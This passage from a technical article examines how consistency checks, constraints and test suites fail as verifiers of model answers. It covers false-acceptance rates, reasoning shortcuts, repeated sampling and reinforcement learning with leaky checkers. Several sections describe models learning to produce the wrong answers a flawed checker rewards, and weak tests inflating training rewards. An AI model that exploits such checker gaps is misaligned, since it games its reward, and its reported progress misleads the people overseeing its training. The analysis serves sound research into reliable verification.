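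Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found the opposite relation in medicine. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after allowing for benchmark performance. To measure consistency, they had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produce something with a stated property and later judge whether it had that property. For example, a model would rewrite a question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then try to answer it. Ten models is a small sample, and the physicians' list covers particular known mistakes, not errors in general. Still, ranking models by consistency could favor one that makes more mistakes.

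### Carrying a rate over to questions nobody can label

If a false-acceptance rate from labelled questions also held for unlabelled ones, it would be possible to estimate how many of the unlabelled answers are wrong. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

share of answers that are wrong = violation rate ÷ (1 − false-acceptance rate).

Suppose 5% of tests on the new questions produce a violation, and correct answers never do. If the check misses 75% of wrong answers, 20% of the answers are wrong. If it misses 90%, half are wrong, and if it misses 95%, all of them are. The estimate is least reliable for weak checks, because a small error in the false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers the check misses) then changes the estimate a lot. Without that rate, we can conclude only that at least 5% of the tests contain an error.

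It is safest to apply the rate to new questions when their labels are missing only because they are expensive. Someone can then label a random sample of the new questions and measure the rate directly, with the usual sampling error. That isn't possible when nobody knows any of the answers, as with open research problems, and the labelled questions are bound to be different from the new ones and probably easier.

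As with casting out nines, the false-acceptance rate depends on the mix of errors. Suppose the check accepts every error that comes from a falsehood the model has learned, and 20% of all other errors. If half the errors come from learned falsehoods, the false-acceptance rate is 60%, and if nine in ten do, it is 92%. A rate of 60% measured on school mathematics could therefore be far off for history, even with the same model and relation.

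Results depend on which labelled set is used. MetaQA missed 21% of GPT-3.5's errors on one set and 45% on another. Paleka and colleagues' rule for opposite events correlated with the Brier score at 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other, though both covered the same few months. Tan and colleagues' classifier scored 79% on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors in science when trained on science questions, but 73% when trained on trivia.

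Changing the model or its settings can matter as much as changing the questions. Althoubi found that the smaller Qwen3 model gave its correct answers a higher probability than its wrong ones with reasoning switched off, but a lower one with reasoning switched on. A false-acceptance rate measured in one mode therefore needs to be measured again in the other.

Instructions that make a model satisfy a particular relation cause a similar problem. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and then answer both questions together. Strong violations fell from 11% to 3% for opposite events, but rose from 13% to 17% for paraphrases and from 59% to 69% for Bayes' rule. Any earlier estimate of how many errors the opposite-event test misses no longer applies, because the model now produces its answers in a way designed to pass that test.

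A partial test is to sort labelled questions by difficulty and check whether the false-acceptance rate on the easier ones predicts the rate on the hardest. If it does so across several subjects, with the same model and settings, there is some reason to extend the prediction to slightly harder questions. If the rate keeps rising with difficulty, the rate on the hardest labelled questions is better treated as a minimum for harder ones. Neither result guarantees anything about questions harder than those labelled.

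Forecasting allows a more direct test because the correct answers eventually become known. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks based on 900 questions that will have answers by the end of 2028. Anyone who records a model's forecasts now can later test whether the rules that tracked accuracy over a few months also track it over several years.

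## What happens when a constraint is used to train or select

A model trained on a constraint learns a rule for producing answers, and a wrong rule may satisfy the constraint on every training example. The constraint therefore has to rule out wrong rules as well as wrong answers.

### Two symbols and their parity

Suppose a neural network looks at two handwritten symbols, each a 0 or a 1. Its only training label is the parity of the pair, which is 0 if the symbols are the same and 1 if they differ. If the network reads both symbols by the same rule, there are four rules it could learn.

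| How the network reads the symbols | Pairs with the right parity | Pairs with the right sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 0 as 1, and 1 as 0 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Both as 0 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Both as 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The rule that swaps 0 and 1 always gives the right parity, because the two swaps cancel out. One of the three wrong rules therefore passes the parity check, and more examples would not help, since the table already includes all four pairs. If the trainers give the sum instead, no wrong rule fits all four pairs. But if their examples include only pairs of different symbols, the rule that swaps 0 and 1 also gets every sum right.

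The network with the swapped reading always gets parity right but fails when someone uses its readings for anything else. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) study such "reasoning shortcuts" in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. In the systems they study, a network reads concepts from an image and fixed rules turn those concepts into a label. In their example, a car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network that reads pedestrians as red lights stops correctly every time. If engineers then reuse it in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, it will drive at pedestrians.

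### Counting the readings that fit

Let g be the true symbols in an example, β(g) the label that follows from them, and α(g) the network's reading. A reading fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data.

Marconato and colleagues count the readings α that meet this condition. The correct reading is always one of them, and the rest are shortcuts. They assume that each image determines its symbols and that the symbols determine one label.

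If the data include every combination of symbols and the network can read each combination as a whole, a simple formula counts the readings that fit the labels. Each of the N_y combinations with label y can be read as any of those N_y, which gives N_y to the power N_y possibilities, and multiplying over the labels gives the total. With three binary symbols labeled by their parity, four combinations have each label, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 of the 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) possible readings fit.

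When the constraint is the sum of two handwritten digits, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ of 10²⁰⁰ possible readings fit. The constraint rejects all but about one in 10¹²¹ readings but still leaves an enormous number of wrong ones. If the network instead reads each digit separately by the same rule, only the correct reading fits, because two copies of the digit c must add up to 2c, which determines how the network reads c.

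The counts match what happened in training. Marconato and colleagues trained three types of system until they had 30 runs of each that predicted the labels almost perfectly. When the network read the symbols jointly, every run on three-symbol parity learned a shortcut, as did 83% to 100% of the runs on digit sums, depending on the system. No run on either task learned a shortcut when the network read the symbols separately.

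The formula doesn't cover incomplete data or networks that read symbols separately. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) handles these cases by turning the question into model counting, or counting the ways to make a logical formula true. The logical formula's variables describe a reading, and its clauses require the right label for every training example, so each solution is one reading that fits. Existing solvers can count the solutions, exactly or approximately, before anyone trains a network.

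They applied this to three binary symbols, labelled with either their parity or their logical AND (1 only if all three are 1). Their counts match a pool of 384 readings, in which the network can mix up the positions and read each one by any of the four rules in the first table. They count all the fitting readings as shortcuts, but the numbers seem to include the correct reading, so the last column leaves it out.

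| Training data | Label | Readings that fit | Wrong readings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | AND | 6 | 1.3% |
| All eight combinations | Parity | 24 | 6.0% |
| One example, labelled 1 | AND | 48 | 12% |
| One example | Parity | 192 | 50% |
| One example, labelled 0 | AND | 336 | 87% |

With full data, parity accepts 6% of the wrong readings in this pool. It accepts 0.4% if the network reads all three symbols jointly. It accepts none if the network reads each symbol by the same rule and keeps them in order, because three swaps don't cancel out. The network's design determines which wrong rules it can learn, and therefore which errors are in the pool.

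### Extra supervision

Trainers can reduce the number of shortcuts by adding information. For three-symbol parity read jointly, giving the true symbols for one combination of each parity cuts the 65,536 possible readings to 4³ × 4³ = 4,096. If the network must instead reconstruct the image from the symbols it assigns, no two combinations can be assigned the same symbols, which leaves 4! × 4! = 576 readings. Using both methods leaves 3! × 3! = 36.

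A second task can help just as much, because the network's reading of the digits must then fit both sets of labels. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on only three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The sums 1, 2 and 4 also fit a network that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The products 0, 0 and 3 rule out that reading but allow others, such as reading 2 as any number, because 2 is only multiplied by 0. Only the correct reading fits both the sums and the products.

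The results below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for one of the three systems.

| Training labels | Score on labels | Score on digits |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 99.5% | 0% |
| Products | 100% | 76% |
| Both | 100% | 99.8% |

Even when only one reading fits the constraint, a network may not learn it. In another task, each training pair contained either two even digits or two odd digits, and the network read each digit separately. The equations in Marconato and colleagues' paper allow six readings of the even digits and six of the odd ones, so 36 combinations fit. (The paper prints 7 × 7, but one of its seven solutions needs a digit outside 0 to 9.) Labelling just the digits 4 and 9 leaves only the correct reading, but with those labels the three systems scored between 0% and 22% on digits. Adding reconstruction and a penalty for using only a few digits raised two of them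 to 96% and 98%, but the third reached only 47%.

The count shows which rules have a perfect score, but training may stop at a rule that doesn't, or give the extra labels too little weight. In a task with real driving scenes, the number of readings that fit has over 900 digits. Supervising the concepts in that task raised the concept score from 39% to 61%, while the driving-action score fell from 71% to 68%.

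### Deciding whether only one reading fits

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) examines how hard it is to find out whether a set of constraints leaves any shortcuts. It mostly considers readings that give every symbol a different value.

Suppose four symbols stand for the digits 0 to 3. The first and last add up to 3, and so do the middle two. Of the 24 possible readings, 8 satisfy both constraints. Revealing the true value of one symbol leaves two readings (the paper's introduction says four, but one of its later examples also gives two). Revealing a second value, for a symbol in the other pair, leaves only the correct one. No method can always identify the correct reading from a single value, because four possible values can't distinguish eight readings.

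Checking only whether swapping two values breaks a constraint can miss other wrong answers that satisfy it. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, in that order, and each must be one more than the previous one, counting 0 as one more than 2. Swapping any two values breaks this constraint, but the wrong readings 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy it.

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of constraints is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut, once found, can be checked quickly against the constraints, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions that can each be checked quickly. Finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes the shortcuts is NP-hard.

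These results concern the worst case, and solvers can still handle many practical problems. A simple repair that always works is to find a shortcut, give the true value of one symbol that it gets wrong, and repeat. Each step removes at least one shortcut, but the repair may add more constraints than necessary and requires someone who knows the true values.

### PABI: predicting how much a constraint will help

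A constraint can be useful in training even if it leaves many wrong rules possible, because other data may rule those out. *Foreseeing the Benefits of Incidental Supervision* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure called PABI for predicting the benefit. The measure covers constraints, missing labels, wrong labels and labels borrowed from other tasks.

The measure comes from a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits how badly a trained model can do on new data. The learner starts with a prior, which gives each possible rule a probability. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic term, the bound says that after m training examples the extra error on new data is at most about

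√(D ÷ m).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the prior. If one rule is correct and the prior gives it probability q, then D = −ln q, so a prior that favours the correct rule gives a tighter bound. Let D₀ be the divergence for the original prior and D₁ the divergence after the learner has used the constraint or other signal to improve the prior. Then

PABI = √(1 − D₁ ÷ D₀).

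This is 0 if the signal adds nothing and 1 if it identifies the correct rule. Nobody knows the correct rule in advance, so He and colleagues replace D₁ with the entropy of the improved prior, which measures how uncertain the prior still is. If the original prior is uniform over K rules, D₀ is ln K.

If a constraint eliminates some rules and leaves the rest equally likely, the approximation equals the square root of the share of bits removed. For the three constraints of Ning and colleagues, this gives 0.72 for ranking, 0.33 for tagging and 0.27 for the ban on shared tasks. PABI therefore places tagging above the ban, unlike the slope of I_k.

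PABI also measures constraints and labels on the same scale. If a fraction u of the words is unlabeled and the rest are labeled correctly, PABI is √(1 − u). The tagging rule for ten-word sentences therefore has the same PABI as correct labels on 11% of the words.

Hangfeng He and colleagues tested PABI on named entity recognition, which means marking names of people, places and so on in text. Their systems had about 31,000 correctly labelled words and another 274,000 with weaker signals. F1 was 38% when the larger set had no labels and 61% when all its labels were correct, and they measured how much of this gap each signal closed. Across all the signals, PABI had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of the gap closed, and a rank correlation of 0.93.

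This is weak evidence about constraints, because the experiment tested them only in combination with partial labels. PABI would correlate somewhat with the gains even if it captured only the benefit of more labels. The experiment doesn't show how well PABI predicts the gain from a constraint alone.

When a network reads both digits jointly, the digit sums remove 61% of the bits, for a PABI of 0.78, but most of the networks trained on the sums without other labels still learned a shortcut. The entity systems also had correctly labelled words, which could help decide between the rules that the constraint allowed.

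### Why selection changes the rate

Trainers can also use a constraint to filter a model's own answers, discarding those that fail and training the model to imitate the rest. Suppose 50% of the answers are correct, 45% contain errors that the constraint catches and 5% contain errors that it misses. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that pass, which is 5/50, or 10%.

If the imitation is perfect, the model stops making errors that the check catches. The check misses every error that remains, so the false-acceptance rate is 100%. In the middle row, the ratio of the model's caught errors to its other answers has fallen by nine tenths.

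| | Correct | Errors caught | Errors missed | False-acceptance rate | Passing answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 10% | 91% |
| Partly trained | 84% | 8% | 8% | 53% | 91% |
| Fully trained | 91% | 0% | 9% | 100% | 91% |

Training has improved the model, but the check no longer helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, because every answer now passes. Someone who still used the old 10% pass rate for wrong answers in the odds formula would calculate a 99% chance that a passing answer is correct, when the true figure is 91%. Further rounds of the same filtering change nothing.

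The last column stays the same because the filter treats correct answers and missed errors alike. The ratio of correct answers to missed errors is ten to one both before and after filtering.

A second check that was not used in training can reject a larger share of wrong answers after training than before. Suppose the first check catches 90% of the original model's errors, and the second catches 30% of those and 80% of the rest. The second check then rejects 35% of all wrong answers before training. If training removes every error the first check catches, the second rejects 80% of those that remain. Rates measured on the original model are therefore a poor guide to which check to use on the trained one. Whether the second check's rate rises or falls depends on how much the errors it catches overlap with those the first check catches.

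### Sampling until an answer passes

The same arithmetic limits repeated sampling, a method that involves no training, in which one asks the model repeatedly and accepts the first answer that passes a check. A perfect check eventually finds a correct answer if the model ever produces one, but an imperfect check may accept a wrong answer first. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Stroebl and colleagues found that these false acceptances limit what repeated sampling can achieve, no matter how much computing is used.

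Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p and is wrong but passes with probability q, and the check never rejects a correct answer. The chance of ending with a correct answer within n attempts is

p ÷ (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)ⁿ).

The second factor approaches 1 as n grows, so the ceiling is p ÷ (p + q), which is also the probability that a passing answer is correct. The table compares the model above, which is right half the time, with a source that is right 10% of the time. The check for that source accepts 20% of its wrong answers.

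| Attempts allowed | Right half the time: correct answer accepted | Right 10% of the time: correct answer accepted | Right 10% of the time: wrong answer accepted | Right 10% of the time, perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 5 | 89% | 29% | 52% | 41% |
| 10 | 91% | 34% | 62% | 65% |
| 100 | 91% | 36% | 64% | nearly 100% |

For the weaker source, more attempts mostly replace "no answer" with a wrong answer. If a wrong answer does more harm than none, stopping early may be better.

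These figures assume that every question is equally hard. In practice, there may be questions that a model never solves but sometimes answers wrongly in a way that passes the check. On those questions, more attempts make the user more likely to end up with a wrong answer. The ceiling for a whole set of questions depends on how many of these it contains, which an average false-acceptance rate doesn't show.

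### Youden's index and random errors

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of what happens when the checker makes mistakes.

If the checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a correct answer scores 1 minus the false-rejection rate on average, and a wrong one scores the false-acceptance rate. The difference is Youden's index:

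J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate.

Common training methods use only the difference between each answer's score and its group's average. If the checker's errors are random, they weaken the training signal by the factor J. For a true invariant checked exactly, J is the rejection rate. In the selection example, J falls from 0.9 to 0, and at 0 the check provides no training signal.

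Gupta and Joshi report an analysis by Rad and colleagues, who predict the outcome from the sign of J. If J is positive, the model improves, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. If J is zero, it drifts without learning, and if J is negative, it gets worse until it collapses. Coding experiments agreed with these predictions.

Checkers with the same J can still lead to different results. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for a perfect checker. The type of error also affects what a pass means. A checker that rejects 70% of correct answers and all wrong ones has the same J as one that accepts all correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. A pass from the first proves that an answer is correct, but a pass from the second multiplies the odds that it is correct by only 1.4.

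Models can learn even when many of the scores they train on are randomly wrong. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems even though the researchers reversed the scores for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. With correct scores it reached 76%. With 50% reversed, where J is zero, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is 0.4, so a positive J doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

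### Systematic errors

Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer. An invariant's false acceptances are always systematic, because a fixed condition accepts the same wrong answer every time. Random errors partly cancel out over many attempts, but systematic errors reward the same mistake whenever it occurs.

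The survey describes controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a model trained with a correct checker got 85.6% of the answers right. When the checker also rewarded wrong answers that had a certain feature, accuracy was 64.3% for one feature and 0.6% for another. The drop in accuracy depended on how much the feature improved an answer's chance of a reward and how often the model already produced that feature. When the checker rewarded one feature only half the time, the model did not come to rely on it.

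Two checkers with the same J can therefore have very different effects. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can learn to produce the errors a checker accepts matters more than how common those errors are at first. They compared studies that used different models, tasks and training methods, so their conclusion is better supported as a general pattern than as a prediction for a particular checker.

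The rates also change with the model. In one study in the survey, a checker that works without a reference answer accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a strong one. The HumanEval tests showed the same pattern with Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o. A rate measured before training may therefore be too low for the trained model, though Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning. The checker that works without a reference answer also rejected 49% of correct answers on hard problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest.

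### An experiment with weak test suites

Zhang tested how naturally occurring false acceptances affect training. He chose the main comparison and its criterion for success in advance. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks for 400 steps, in two groups of five runs. The groups differed only in the tests that determined the reward. One group used the original tests, about three per task, and the other replaced them with about a hundred automatically generated tests per task.

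Zhang then compared the models on 292 new tasks, using the larger kind of test suite for both groups. Before the experiment, he had decided to consider the weak tests acceptable if he could rule out a loss of 1.5 percentage points or more.

The models trained on the weak tests did 0.2 points worse, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.4 points better to 0.7 points worse. This result therefore met the criterion, as did the results for two other small models. But during training, rewards from the weak tests were 8.4 points higher than those from the strong tests, so anyone judging progress by the rewards would have overestimated it.

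Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the first model that had earned a reward but failed the larger suite, and found that about 48% were actually wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 60%. The rest were not real false acceptances, because they failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or inputs that the task did not allow.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite stayed about the same throughout training, at 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. Elsewhere Zhang gives an overall share of 8.8%, so the level is less certain than the trend. Continuing training to 800 steps with the other two models also showed no growth, although a small rise could easily have been missed for one of them.

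The false-acceptance rate can change even when this share stays steady. In the selection example, 9% of passing answers are wrong throughout, while the false-acceptance rate rises from 10% to 100%. We would expect Zhang's result if training mainly selected among programs that the model could already write. He also sampled the untrained models and found that they already produced most of the same wrong outputs, which supports this explanation. But scores on the new tasks rose by less than three points, so the models probably kept most of the errors that the tests catch, leaving the false-acceptance rate little room to change.

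The results may differ from those of the arithmetic experiments because the errors were more varied. In the arithmetic experiments, a single feature earned a reward on any question, whereas the wrong programs passed because of gaps in the tests for particular tasks. On the task with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. Training on such rewards gives a model little, good or bad, that it can apply to new tasks. But the models were small and the training was short, and Zhang does not claim that the result holds for larger models or longer runs.

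A measurement that took little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would often give undeserved rewards. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the larger suite. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the same share during training. On the 77 tasks where the first measurement had found any such programs, 46% of the programs rewarded during training failed the larger suite, compared with 2% on the other tasks.

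The average for all tasks before training was 15.3%. Gupta and Joshi seem to report this number as a false-acceptance rate (the share of failing programs that the original tests accept), which is a different quantity. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the undeserved rewards.
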